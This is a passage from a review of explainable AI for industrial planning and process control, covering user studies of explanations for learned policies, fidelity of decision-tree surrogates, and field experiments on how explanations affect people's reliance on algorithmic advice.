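The site made 79% of participants more confident in AI-made schedules. Haid and colleagues treat this as a success, but they didn't check in their survey whether the added confidence was justified. The same share thought it important for the shift planner to understand the system, so that the planner can adapt and explain schedules. Workers may therefore get many of their explanations from the planner rather than a screen.

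### Two kinds of engineer at Infineon

Mević and Krivić, in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (2026), interviewed four engineers at Infineon about virtual metrology, for about 15 minutes each. In virtual metrology, a model predicts a property such as film thickness on a chip from the machine's sensor data, so that staff can skip a physical measurement. The engineers rarely used AI in their daily work and mostly described what a future system would have to do.

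Two of them keep the production process running. They wanted to know what was wrong at that moment and where to look, but didn't need to know how the model works. They asked for alerts when values go outside their limits, and wanted the system to recognise when maintenance or a change of product had altered the conditions.

The other two, who develop new processes, wanted a basic understanding of how the algorithm reaches its decisions, a measure of its confidence, and a way to tell whether it had enough data for an unusual case. They also wanted to ask what would happen to the product if they changed particular parameters.

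The engineers interviewed commonly expected the system to run in parallel with existing procedures first. They wanted both evidence from years of correct predictions and explanations that would help them find the fault when a prediction was wrong.

None of the engineers asked for attribution scores. This is only weak evidence against them, because the interviewer asked open questions and few engineers would request a statistical method by name. The engineers' wishes included seeing which inputs the system uses, which is close to what attribution provides. They were also interested in confidence measures, whereas the flotation and pulp operators had one on their screen and mostly ignored it. The difference may come from their roles, or from the engineers imagining a display that the operators actually had to read.

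### Tests with learned policies

Researchers seldom test their explanations for reinforcement learning on people. Of the 238 papers Saulières counted in the field, only 55 included a user study. The existing tests check people's understanding against a right answer, which the plant studies mostly don't do.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, tested 231 people on a policy that drives a simulated car along a three-lane highway. Each person received the policy's rules in one of four forms: a decision tree, a text generated from the tree, an easier version of that text, or a program of if-else statements. All four came from the same tree, so differences in the results should come from the presentation.

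The participants predicted a self-driving car's actions before and after seeing the explanation, and rated how usable and trustworthy it was. They rated text as significantly more usable than the tree, but the tree helped them predict the car's actions significantly better. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports the same mismatch between preference and performance, also for a self-driving car, with p-values below 0.001 for both.

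This measured advantage with ordinary people supports the use of trees. It is also a reason for caution about replacing a tree with a paragraph from a language model just because staff say they prefer the paragraph. Trees may work better because a person can follow one branch and skip the rest, whereas in a text they first have to find the sentence that applies, but the study did not test this explanation.

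People's experience in computer science also affected the results, as did a one-minute video shown at the start, in which the car either reached the finish line or crashed. The same policy produced both videos. In a plant, an operator who has just seen a learned controller fail may therefore react differently to an explanation than one who has just seen it succeed.

A newer comparison, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), includes feature attribution. The researchers trained policies to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They recruited 100 people online, showed them explanations of individual decisions, and asked which goal the policy was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each type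 of explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past case | a video of what the policy did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | a text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | a sentence describing the policy's next action | 28.7% |
| Feature attribution | an image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

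Only the videos of past cases worked for all four goals. The result for expected rewards came largely from the goal of losing a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time because it was the only goal with negative rewards. With feature attribution, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the policy would look at what they would look at themselves when pursuing a goal. The operators who read importance as cause made a similar mistake.

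The question favoured explanations that show what happens next over feature attribution, which explains only one action. A highlighted game image is also harder to interpret than a chart with named sensors. Still, the question is fair to ask about a scheduler, because whether job A must wait depends on how the reward weighs lateness against machine time.

Participants also rated how well they understood each type of explanation and how easily they could identify the goals with it. Neither rating correlated with how many goals they got right. More confident answers were more often correct with the videos, but less often correct with the sentence describing the next action. An operator who feels sure after reading such a sentence might be more likely to misjudge the policy.

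Two smaller studies found less conflict between ratings and performance. Boggess and colleagues showed 20 people two kinds of summary of how a group of agents works together. The new kind helped participants answer questions about the agents' coordination, but participants preferred it only slightly. The researchers suspect that the familiar flowchart layout of the older summaries raised their ratings. Plant staff are also used to certain layouts, such as trend plots and Gantt charts, so they may rate a new display lower at first even if it works better.

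*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares a tool that lets people search for video clips of an agent's behaviour with a fixed selection of clips. People who could search felt more in control and were more satisfied, and six of the eight adjusted their confidence in line with the evidence. With the fixed clips, several people complained that they couldn't find a case that would prove their idea wrong. A planner who suspects that the scheduler always favours short jobs also needs to look for counterexamples, and can't do so on a screen that explains only the current decision.

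These experiments show that ratings cannot reliably replace a test of understanding. This weakens much of the evidence from plants and from user studies of contrastive schedules, which consists largely of ratings and interviews. The preference for past cases is better supported than most, because operators already work from past cases and videos of them did best in the Ms. Pacman test. But nobody has tested this kind of explanation on plant staff with a learned policy. Counterfactuals for reinforcement learning are at an even earlier stage. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have applied them only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

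### What five or fourteen people can establish

Small samples are good at finding problems. If a fifth of all operators would misread a chart in a certain way, the chance that at least one of n operators does so in a test is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five operators and 96% for 14. The EXPLAIN interviews are therefore strong evidence that operators can mistake importance for cause, and a developer should fix such problems without waiting for a larger study.

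Small samples are much worse at measuring how common a preference is. Four out of five operators preferred the combined explanation, but even if the five had been a random sample, the true share among all such operators could be from about 28% to 99% at the 95% confidence level. The 11 planners were the whole team, so their answers describe that team completely, but they can't show what planners want at a company with other products and software. At Infineon, with two engineers in each role, the differences between roles could also be differences between four individuals.

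A better study would test several kinds of explanation of the same learned policy on working planners. Each planner would study sets of the policy's decisions, each explained in a different way (paths through a decision tree, attribution scores, what-if comparisons or similar past cases) or not at all, with the order varied between planners. After each set, the planner would predict the policy's choices in new situations, with no explanation on the screen and no more time than a real shift allows. Planners would rate the explanations last.

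The choice of situations matters most. In half of them, the policy should do something an experienced planner would not. Otherwise, planners could score well by saying what they would have done themselves, as most of the EXPLAIN operators did.

If one form led to 60% correct predictions and another to 75%, researchers would need about 150 independent answers for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forty planners who made ten predictions per form would provide 400 answers per form, which leaves some margin for the fact that answers from the same person tend to be alike. Each planner would make 50 predictions, which would take less than an hour at one minute each, plus the time to study the examples.

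Forty planners is nearly four times as many as were on the team in the German study, so several companies would have to take part and agree on a simulated shop that all their planners would recognise. The researchers should also repeat the test after a month of regular use, because planners who struggle with attribution charts on the first day may read them easily by then.

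## How much is lost when a policy is simplified or summarised

A planner can fully understand an explanation and still be misled, because the explanation may not match what the policy does. Researchers have measured this mismatch mainly for surrogate models, and the right measure depends on how the plant uses the surrogate. If a decision tree replaces the policy network, the tree's return matters, and disagreements with the network matter only if they lower that return. If the network keeps running the machine and the tree only explains it, the tree's return is irrelevant, and the planner needs to know whether the tree matches the network on the decision being explained.

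### Four measures of a surrogate

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a way to choose between several simple controllers fitted to the same network. Their framework uses four measures:

- Action agreement is the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. Many papers call this fidelity.
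- Difference in return is how much less (or more) the surrogate earns than the network, averaged over many runs.
- Value error compares the returns one starting state at a time. An engineer starts both controllers in the same state, notes the gap between their returns, repeats this for many states, and takes the root mean square of the gaps. Dividing by the largest return gives a relative figure.
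- Model size is the number of adjustable parameters, although the number of leaves or tests tells a reader more.

Value error counts differences that cancel out in an average. If the tree earns 10 points less than the network on Monday's queue and 10 points more on Tuesday's, the average difference in return is zero, but the value error is 10 points before scaling.

Action agreement depends heavily on which states the engineer tests. Dahlin and colleagues used a grid of states for a pole-balancing task, and they suspect that a good controller rarely reaches many of them. A plant should test on states from real or simulated shifts that were not used to fit the tree. These should be states the network reaches if the tree explains the network, or states the tree reaches if it replaces the network.

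### A shift with 200 decisions

Suppose an engineer has fitted two trees to a scheduling policy and compares them with it over a shift of 200 decisions.

| | 95% tree | 90% tree |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the network | 190 | 180 |
| Mistakes costing one minute | 9 | 20 |
| Mistakes costing 40 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| Total time lost | 49 minutes | 20 minutes |

The 95% tree loses more than twice as much time as the 90% tree, because one of its mistakes leaves the bottleneck machine idle for 40 minutes. If a tree is going to replace the network, the 90% tree is the better choice.

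Action agreement counts every mistake equally. VIPER's weights correct for this while the tree is being fitted, and *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a related quantity, value regret, to fit trees that decide when an overloaded language-model service should lower its quality. Written for a return, it is

value regret = Σ μ(s) × [Q(s, network's action) − Q(s, tree's action)]

where μ(s) is how often state s occurs. If the minutes in the table are the gaps in Q-value, the regret is 0.245 minutes per decision for the 95% tree and 0.1 for the 90% tree.

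Adding up mistakes like this works only if the loss from each one includes its effects on the rest of the shift. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) relies on an older result, the performance-difference lemma, to do this exactly. States where the two policies agree add nothing to the gap in return, so the engineer only has to examine the disagreements. For each disagreement that arises while the network runs the shop, the engineer simulates the network's action and the tree's action, lets the tree make all later decisions in both cases, and records the difference in return. On average, these differences add up to the whole gap.

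Agreement alone guarantees very little. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that the gap in outcome between two policies is at most

B × min(1, sum of the chances of disagreeing at each step)

where B is the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes. With 95% agreement over 200 decisions the sum is 10, so the cap of 1 applies and the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of B, the tree could disagree on only one decision in 2,000. Real losses are usually far smaller than this worst case, but the engineer has to run the tree to find out.

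The comparison changes if the network keeps making the decisions, because neither tree can then idle the bottleneck. Software can compare the tree's choice with the network's and withhold the explanation when they differ. The planner would get no explanation for 10 decisions with the 95% tree and 20 with the 90% tree, which favours the 95% tree. But the 10 decisions it leaves unexplained include the one where the network avoided a 40-minute stoppage that the simpler rule would have caused, and the planner may want that one explained most.

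### Four studies of size and performance

The older results come mostly from small benchmark tasks. On one of these, Mountain Car, Dahlin and colleagues' network had 1,419 parameters. Ordinary trees with seven to nine levels of tests matched or slightly beat it with 330 to 570 parameters. Dahlin and colleagues also tried soft trees, in which each test weighs all the inputs and gives a probability of going left or right. The best soft tree had five levels and 190 parameters. Deeper soft trees agreed with the network less, apparently because they had fitted quirks of the training data, and those with more than seven levels had more parameters than the network. Driving a simulated racing car from camera images required much deeper ordinary trees, with 16 levels for a single track and 20 for a set of three.

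Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, produced far smaller trees. They used oblique tests, as ORCAID later did, in a training loop similar to DAgger's. Their trees solved all seven benchmark tasks with at most seven levels and 5 to 890 parameters, compared with 9,155 to 734,806 parameters for the networks. A tree with only two levels could control a lunar lander with eight inputs. Ordinary trees trained in the same way failed on the lander and one other task even with ten levels. On six of the seven tasks, at least one oblique tree equalled or beat the network.

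A small number of parameters doesn't make a rule readable, though. Their tree for balancing a pole on a cart has a single test:

4.904x − 0.1829v + 19.1497θ + 1.5203ω ≤ −0.0003

Here x and v are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and speed of rotation. Engelhardt and colleagues acknowledge that a sum of different physical quantities has no direct physical meaning. To find out which inputs mattered, they changed one weight at a time and reran the task. The angle mattered most, and removing the cart's speed made no difference. They did not test whether people could follow the rules.

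The study closest to a job shop concerns computer clusters, where a scheduler decides which waiting job to run next. Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, fitted decision trees to a learned scheduler using 10,000 recorded jobs from each of two supercomputers, then tested them on 2,500 more. Trees with 10 or 12 levels increased average waiting time by at most 3% on one machine and 5% on the other, compared with the learned scheduler. They still cut waiting by up to 70% and 36%, respectively, compared with first-come-first-served.

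To shrink the trees, Li and colleagues left out states with three or fewer jobs waiting, reasoning that the choice matters little when the queue is short. This made the trees up to 34% and 48% smaller and increased waiting by no more than 2%. The shortcut would be risky in a shop with long changeovers. At 10:00 the milling machine has only two jobs waiting, so the method would discard that state, although the wrong choice there loses 20 points.

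A tree with ten levels can have up to 1,024 leaves, and Li and colleagues print only the top two levels. Those were enough to expose a badly designed reward. They had trained one network with a reward that included the time each job had already waited, which seemed a sensible way to reduce delays. The top of its tree tested mainly waiting time, and further analysis showed that the policy behaved much like first-come-first-served. With a better reward, the tree tested mainly job length, and waits and delays fell by up to 66%. An engineer looking for such a fault needs a tree that gets the main pattern right, even if it gets many individual decisions wrong.

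Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis at TU Wien, measured both agreement and success. The averages for ordinary trees across three benchmark tasks were:

| Levels of tests | Action agreement | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.7% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 40.7% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 46.0% |

Adding a third level to the trees raised their agreement with the network by only five percentage points, but trees that had been nearly useless then solved two runs in five. The relationship between agreement and success also varied by task. Five-level trees for the lunar lander agreed with the network about 70% of the time and almost never landed successfully. Trees for Mountain Car agreed more than 95% of the time, yet solved their task less often than some pole-balancing trees with lower agreement.

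Stieger fitted trees to an existing learned controller for heating and ventilation. A six-level tree chose the same control strategy as the network 90% of the time in the final year of data, which was held out for testing. A second tree, for the setpoints, was off by an average of 0.78 °C and 3.88 percentage points of relative humidity. In one zone the temperature setpoint was off by 1.81 °C, which people in the room might well notice. Stieger had no access to the simulated building and so couldn't run either tree in it, which leaves their effect on energy use and comfort unknown. Stieger calls the setpoint tree a viable substitute for the network, but the results support using the trees only as a rough description of the controller.

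### Newer results on harder control tasks

Ringer and Tokic compared trees of up to 1,024 leaves with the networks they came from on ten simulated tasks. The trees lost little or no performance on the simple tasks, but they earned only 56% of the network's reward on the half-cheetah and 46% on a two-legged walker, both robots that move several joints at once. A process unit with many interacting valves may be closer to the walker than to a simple task like Mountain Car. Using linear formulas in the leaves, as ORCAID does, reduces this loss.

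A decision tree quickly becomes too long to read as levels are added. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees had about 1,800 tests each at 15 levels and about 4,200 at 20.

A tree of a given size can lose less if it grows unevenly. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) repeatedly split the leaf that differs most from the network until the tree reaches its limit on tests. Branches stay short where the network's choice is simple. They fitted trees of 3 to 31 tests to a heat-pump controller and ran them on 14 held-out days. With enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size.

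Return may not reflect added equipment wear, which matters to maintenance engineers. An ordinary decision tree's output changes in fixed steps, so *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) also measures how often a pole-balancing tree reverses the direction of its push. A tree that reverses often could keep a valve close enough to its setpoint and still wear it out early.

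### When the tree is better than the network

Power-grid control provides the clearest case of a tree that can replace a learned policy but may not explain it well. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to relieve overloaded lines on a small simulated grid by switching how equipment connects at the substations. They then fitted a tree with 100 leaves to imitate it. The tree matched the network's first choice in only 78.3% of test states, but earned 23.3% more reward. It also kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulations, compared with 37 for the network.

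Dmitruka and Freivalds give several likely reasons for the tree's gain over the network. Training had not settled the network on one action in many states, so it sometimes picked a poor one, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. The tree also learned only from stressed states, where the choice matters. Another reason may be that the problem was easy to summarise. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always prescribes the same switching action. They did not compare the tree with a controller that prescribes that action every time, so part of the gain may be achievable without a tree.

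The tree and the network also relied on different inputs. When Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the inputs one at a time, the network depended most on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree on how the equipment was connected. This test is less reliable when inputs are correlated, as they are on a grid. If the result is right, though, an operator who used the tree to understand the network would often see the correct action with the wrong reason, and checking whether the two actions match would not reveal this.

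Engelhardt and colleagues' Mountain Car results show another way a better tree can mislead. The network had learned odd behaviour in some states it never reached in normal runs, and the trees smoothed this behaviour away. This helps if the tree replaces the network. But if the network stays in control and a disturbance pushes the car into one of those states, the tree will predict sensible behaviour that the network won't produce. An engineer auditing a network should therefore choose the surrogate that reproduces its mistakes, not the one with the highest return.

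### Checking the decision on the screen

Fidelity averaged over a whole shift is a poor guide to any one decision. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a more local measure, fidelity at a leaf, which is the estimated probability that the original model gives the same output as the tree for cases that reach that leaf. Suppose 50 of the shift's 200 decisions reach one leaf of the 95% tree, and eight of the tree's ten mistakes occur there. Fidelity is then 84% at that leaf and averages almost 99% across the others. A planner would benefit from seeing the 84% figure when a decision reaches that leaf.

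The fidelity figure also has to be measured on the tree that is displayed. *ReShap* (2026) prints trees cut down to three levels for readability, but it states that the fidelity and return it reports are those of the full trees. On a control-room screen, a reader would naturally assume that the percentage describes the tree beside it.

A different kind of tree covers only what may happen next. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, build it by simulating the network many times from the current state and grouping the results by action. For the milling machine, the first node would be "run B", followed perhaps by "then A" in 85% of the simulations and "then a rush order" in 15%. They tested the method on a policy that chooses the order in which cities start vaccinating. Restricting the network to the branches shown in the tree lowered its score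 by 1.6%, while a LIME model scored 23.0% below the unrestricted network. The comparison gives the tree an advantage, because the network still chose between the tree's branches.

Chance events make such a tree less accurate. In a simple navigation task, Mern and colleagues found that the loss was zero when every move went as intended, 4.4% when 90% of moves did, and 8.0% when 70% did. A tree for a shop with frequent breakdowns would need more branches, so the planner would have more to read.

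### The five views compared

| View | What it shows | What it omits | How to test its accuracy | What an error looks like to an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree fitted to the network | A rule for every state | Exceptions, and the network's own reasons | Compare its choices with the network's, leaf by leaf | A sensible rule that the network doesn't follow |
| Influential inputs | How far each input pushed the choice | The consequences of the choice | Change inputs and see whether the output moves as the scores suggest | A normal-looking chart that points to the wrong sensor |
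| What-if comparison | The expected result of each option | How the network arrived at its choice | Compare predicted and actual results for the option taken | Exact finishing times that turn out wrong |
| Readable policy | The rule that makes the decision | Why its numbers are what they are, and anything outside its inputs | Check that the running program is the one on display, then test its return | An accurate account of a bad decision |
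| Testing and limits | The policy's record and what it cannot do | The reason for any single decision | Compare test conditions with today's, and trip the limits on purpose | A good record from conditions that no longer hold |

An operator could spot few of these errors from the screen alone. Software can immediately catch a tree that leads to the wrong action, and a wrong finishing time shows up within hours. Misleading attribution scores are harder to catch, because nothing that happens later in the shift contradicts them.

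To check the attribution rankings in the thesis, Stieger fixed all but the nine highest-ranked sensors of the ventilation controller at their average values and ran the network on the altered data. The network still selected the same control strategy 97% of the time, so the low-ranked sensors had little influence on that choice in an ordinary year. The setpoints changed more, by an average of 0.75 °C. A sensor that matters only during a fault could still rank low without this test showing that it matters.

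### Breakdowns and other rare states

Planners need explanations most when something unusual has happened, but those situations have the least data. If two of the 200 decisions in a shift follow a breakdown, a decision tree that gets only those two wrong still agrees with the policy 99% of the time. Breakdowns therefore need a separate test, as they do after pruning.

An engineer needs about 60 breakdowns without a disagreement to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that a tree disagrees with the network in fewer than 5% of breakdowns. A shop with one breakdown a week would take more than a year to record them. A simulator can produce 60 in minutes, but only of the kinds that someone thought to program.

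Engineers can also collect difficult states on purpose. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only states in which at least one power line was above 85% of its limit. A shop could likewise record states with a machine down or a rush order waiting. This makes failures in difficult states less likely but doesn't rule them out. In one simulation that ran for the full three weeks, Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree still briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. A test report should list such moments alongside the average return.

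Showing people rare cases can also lower a fidelity score. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that searches for varied demonstrations of a policy's behaviour. For a well-trained policy, many of these demonstrations scored low on fidelity, but the paper argues that the score doesn't measure the value of seeing how the policy handles extreme situations. A planner may learn more from three simulated breakdowns than from 30 typical mornings, provided the screen clearly marks the breakdowns as unusual.

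Even a perfectly faithful explanation may describe a poor decision here, because the network was also trained on few breakdowns. A what-if comparison has an advantage because it can start from the actual state of the shop, with the machine down, and needs no earlier examples of the same breakdown. It still depends on the simulator's estimate of the repair time. For a tree, the software can at least display how many training cases reached the leaf, so that the planner knows to treat a rule based on only four cases, for example, as a guess.

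## Whether explanations improve decisions

Plants pay for explanations in the hope that better decisions will reduce late jobs and wasted machine time. Even an explanation that people understand and that accurately describes the policy may not improve their decisions. A planner can know why the policy scheduled one job before another and still override a good choice or accept a bad one.

### Appropriate reliance

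Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they override, because an overall acceptance rate does not distinguish between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice.

Suppose a policy gives a planner 200 recommendations, each a choice between two jobs, and 180 of them are right. Overriding a right recommendation loses five minutes, and accepting a wrong one loses 40.

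| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 162 of 180 | 178 of 180 | 171 of 180 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Overall acceptance | 86% | 98% | 87.5% |
| Good decisions | 172 | 180 | 187 |
| Time lost | 490 minutes | 730 minutes | 205 minutes |

With the persuasive explanation, the planner follows the policy more often and makes more good decisions, because the policy is usually right. But the plant loses four more hours, because the planner stops catching the mistakes that waste the most time. The informative explanation hardly changes the acceptance rate but cuts the lost time by more than half. A manager who looked only at the acceptance rate, or at how much planners said they trusted the system, would choose the persuasive explanation.

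"Right" here means the best choice given everything that anyone in the plant knew at the time. At the milling machine, running job B first is right under the original reward. But it may be wrong if the planner knows that a truck for job A leaves at 11:15, because A finishes at 11:10 if it goes first and at 11:30 otherwise.

Without help, people don't seem to rely on algorithms to the right degree. Green and a co-author tested how people use predictions from a risk assessment algorithm. Participants could not evaluate the accuracy of the algorithm's predictions or their own, and they did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to its performance.

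### Circuit boards at Siemens

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked workers to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. They analysed results from 48 of the 56 participants, leaving out six who ran out of time and two who approved every board.

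All the workers saw a picture of a defect-free board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw an explanation, a heatmap that highlighted where the defect might be. Both groups saw the same scores, so the experiment isolates the effect of the explanation.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
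| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per image | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds | – |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faultless boards that a worker approves and the share of defective boards that the worker rejects. A worker who approves every board scores 50%. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow the workers down.

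Both parts of appropriate reliance improved, but most of the benefit came from workers overruling the AI less often when it was right. The AI's own scores imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The heatmap therefore prevented about ten wrong overrides per worker, on average, but only about half a wrong acceptance. The evidence that heatmaps help people catch the AI's mistakes is weaker, because each worker had only five to catch.

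Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this as common when people work with AI. With the heatmap, 73.1% of workers did better than the AI alone, although the average advantage was under one percentage point.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The radiologists followed the AI's correct predictions more often (82.1% instead of 72.4%) but overruled its wrong ones less often (50.8% instead of 57.7%). The drop in overruling may be due to chance, since the AI was wrong on only about five of the X-rays.

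If the increase in accepted wrong predictions is real, the heatmaps made the radiologists more accepting of predictions in general. On average, each radiologist accepted about four more right predictions and a third of an extra wrong one, so the heatmaps still helped overall unless accepting a wrong prediction does more than about 13 times as much harm as overruling a right one. That could easily be the case in a control room, where a wrong prediction might concern a reactor's temperature.

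The Siemens task was unusually easy to check. The heatmap shows the worker where to look, and the worker can compare that spot with the faultless board and see that a component is missing. Even people recruited online without factory experience improved by 6.3 points on the same task.

A planner can't check a scheduling choice by looking at one spot, as with a heatmap. If an attribution chart highlights the changeover at the milling machine, the planner can confirm that it takes 40 minutes, but not whether avoiding it is worth making job A another 20 minutes late. That depends on the rest of the shift and on how much each late minute matters. A what-if comparison is easier to check, because the planner can go through its timetable line by line.

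Some process control decisions are more like circuit board inspection, because the operator can check the explanation. For example, if a controller closes a valve because a tank's level sensor reads high, an explanation that names the sensor lets the operator compare its reading with a second gauge.

### When people overruled what they understood

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found the opposite pattern in a field experiment at a large fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*. The company's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school.

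Allocators received recommendations from a readable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, for half of the decisions, and from an opaque machine learning model for the other half. The opaque model used 16 weeks of sales plus promotions and holidays. When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often and got better results with it. When they overruled the readable model, the company had more stockouts and lower revenue.

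DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, and arrived at two explanations. The first is what they call "overconfident troubleshooting", in which allocators who could see how the readable model worked made up stories about why it had gone wrong, and overruled it because they thought they understood the causes better than they did. The second is social proof. Allocators couldn't question the opaque model in this way, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

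The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because the two models also used different data and only the opaque one had the colleagues' backing. An allocator who knew that a holiday was coming had good reason to distrust a model that used only the last three weeks of data. However, DeStefano and colleagues say the models performed similarly, and the worse results suggest that many of the corrections were mistakes. The finding about colleagues may be more useful to a plant, since planners may accept a scheduler more readily if planners they respect have helped to test it. That acceptance is only justified if the tests were good.

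Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022), in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, avoided the problem of different models by giving everyone identical advice. The working paper, by Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), reports an experiment with 509 people recruited online. Each person saw ten periods of demand for each of ten products, forecast the next period, received an algorithm's forecast, and could then revise their own. One group learned nothing about the algorithm, and a second learned that it averaged the ten periods. A third received an explanation of a neural network that produced the same forecasts as the average, with the calculations needed to reproduce them.

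The researchers measured reliance as

weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) ÷ (first forecast − advice)

Someone who first forecasts 900 units, receives advice of 1,000 and settles on 950 has a weight on advice of 50%.

| | No explanation | Average explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
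| Average error of final forecast, in units | 111.2 | 135.0 | 106.8 |

People understood the average best but used its advice least, which made their forecasts worse. Explaining the neural network led people to use its advice more, but the small improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. The algorithm's own mean error was 66.2 units, so all three groups would have done better by copying its forecasts.

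Haubitz and colleagues think people expect an algorithm to be fairly complicated and are disappointed when it isn't. Participants who considered the explained algorithm too simple for the task gave its advice less weight, but those who considered it too complex did not. A planner who learns that a new, readable scheduling policy compares late minutes saved with machine minutes added may therefore conclude that it can't be any good, even if it beats the network it replaced.

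The same researchers also found that people who want an explanation of advice don't necessarily use the advice better when they get one. In a class of 450 students, 94.9% wanted to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. The students then chose which spare parts to stock under a weight limit. Those who were told that the algorithm picked the parts with the highest value for their weight followed its advice less often than those who weren't. *Keep It Mystic?*, by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, reports another forecasting experiment in which explaining a simple algorithm improved understanding but reduced both the use of its advice and performance.

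In the experiment with 509 people, the advice was always the best available, so following it more was always better, and the experiment could not show whether an explanation helps people recognise bad advice. The explanations also described the forecasting method rather than the individual forecast. Knowing that a forecast of 1,000 units is an average, or the output of a network, does not help anyone check whether 1,000 is a good forecast for this product. The heatmaps at Siemens, by contrast, showed workers where to check the AI's answer, though they revealed almost nothing about how it worked.

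### Overrides that carry information

Planners often know things that the algorithm doesn't, unlike participants in a laboratory forecasting task. Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Marrying math and mind* that planning systems can't react in time when a supplier fails to deliver, while planners have unwritten knowledge and can negotiate with people outside the plant. Their search found more than 34,000 articles related to the design of production planning systems, but they ended up with only 24 relevant papers on how people and these systems interact.

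In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested replacing this kind of judgement with an algorithm. They randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points, which suggests that the managers had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Enforcement cases are very different from milling jobs, and the study didn't test explanations, but the result gives plants a reason not to treat every override as a mistake.

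In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm specifies which items packers should put in each box and in what order. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that packers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time overall. They distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly, for example because the items fit the box only in one awkward arrangement.

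Researchers trained a model to predict when a packer would switch to a larger box than the algorithm had specified, and changed the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. They did not try to explain the instructions to the packers. In a large randomised experiment, this reduced switches from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut the average packing time for those packages by 4.5%. If planners keep overriding a scheduler because its sequences are hard to carry out, changing the scheduler is probably a better remedy than explaining it.

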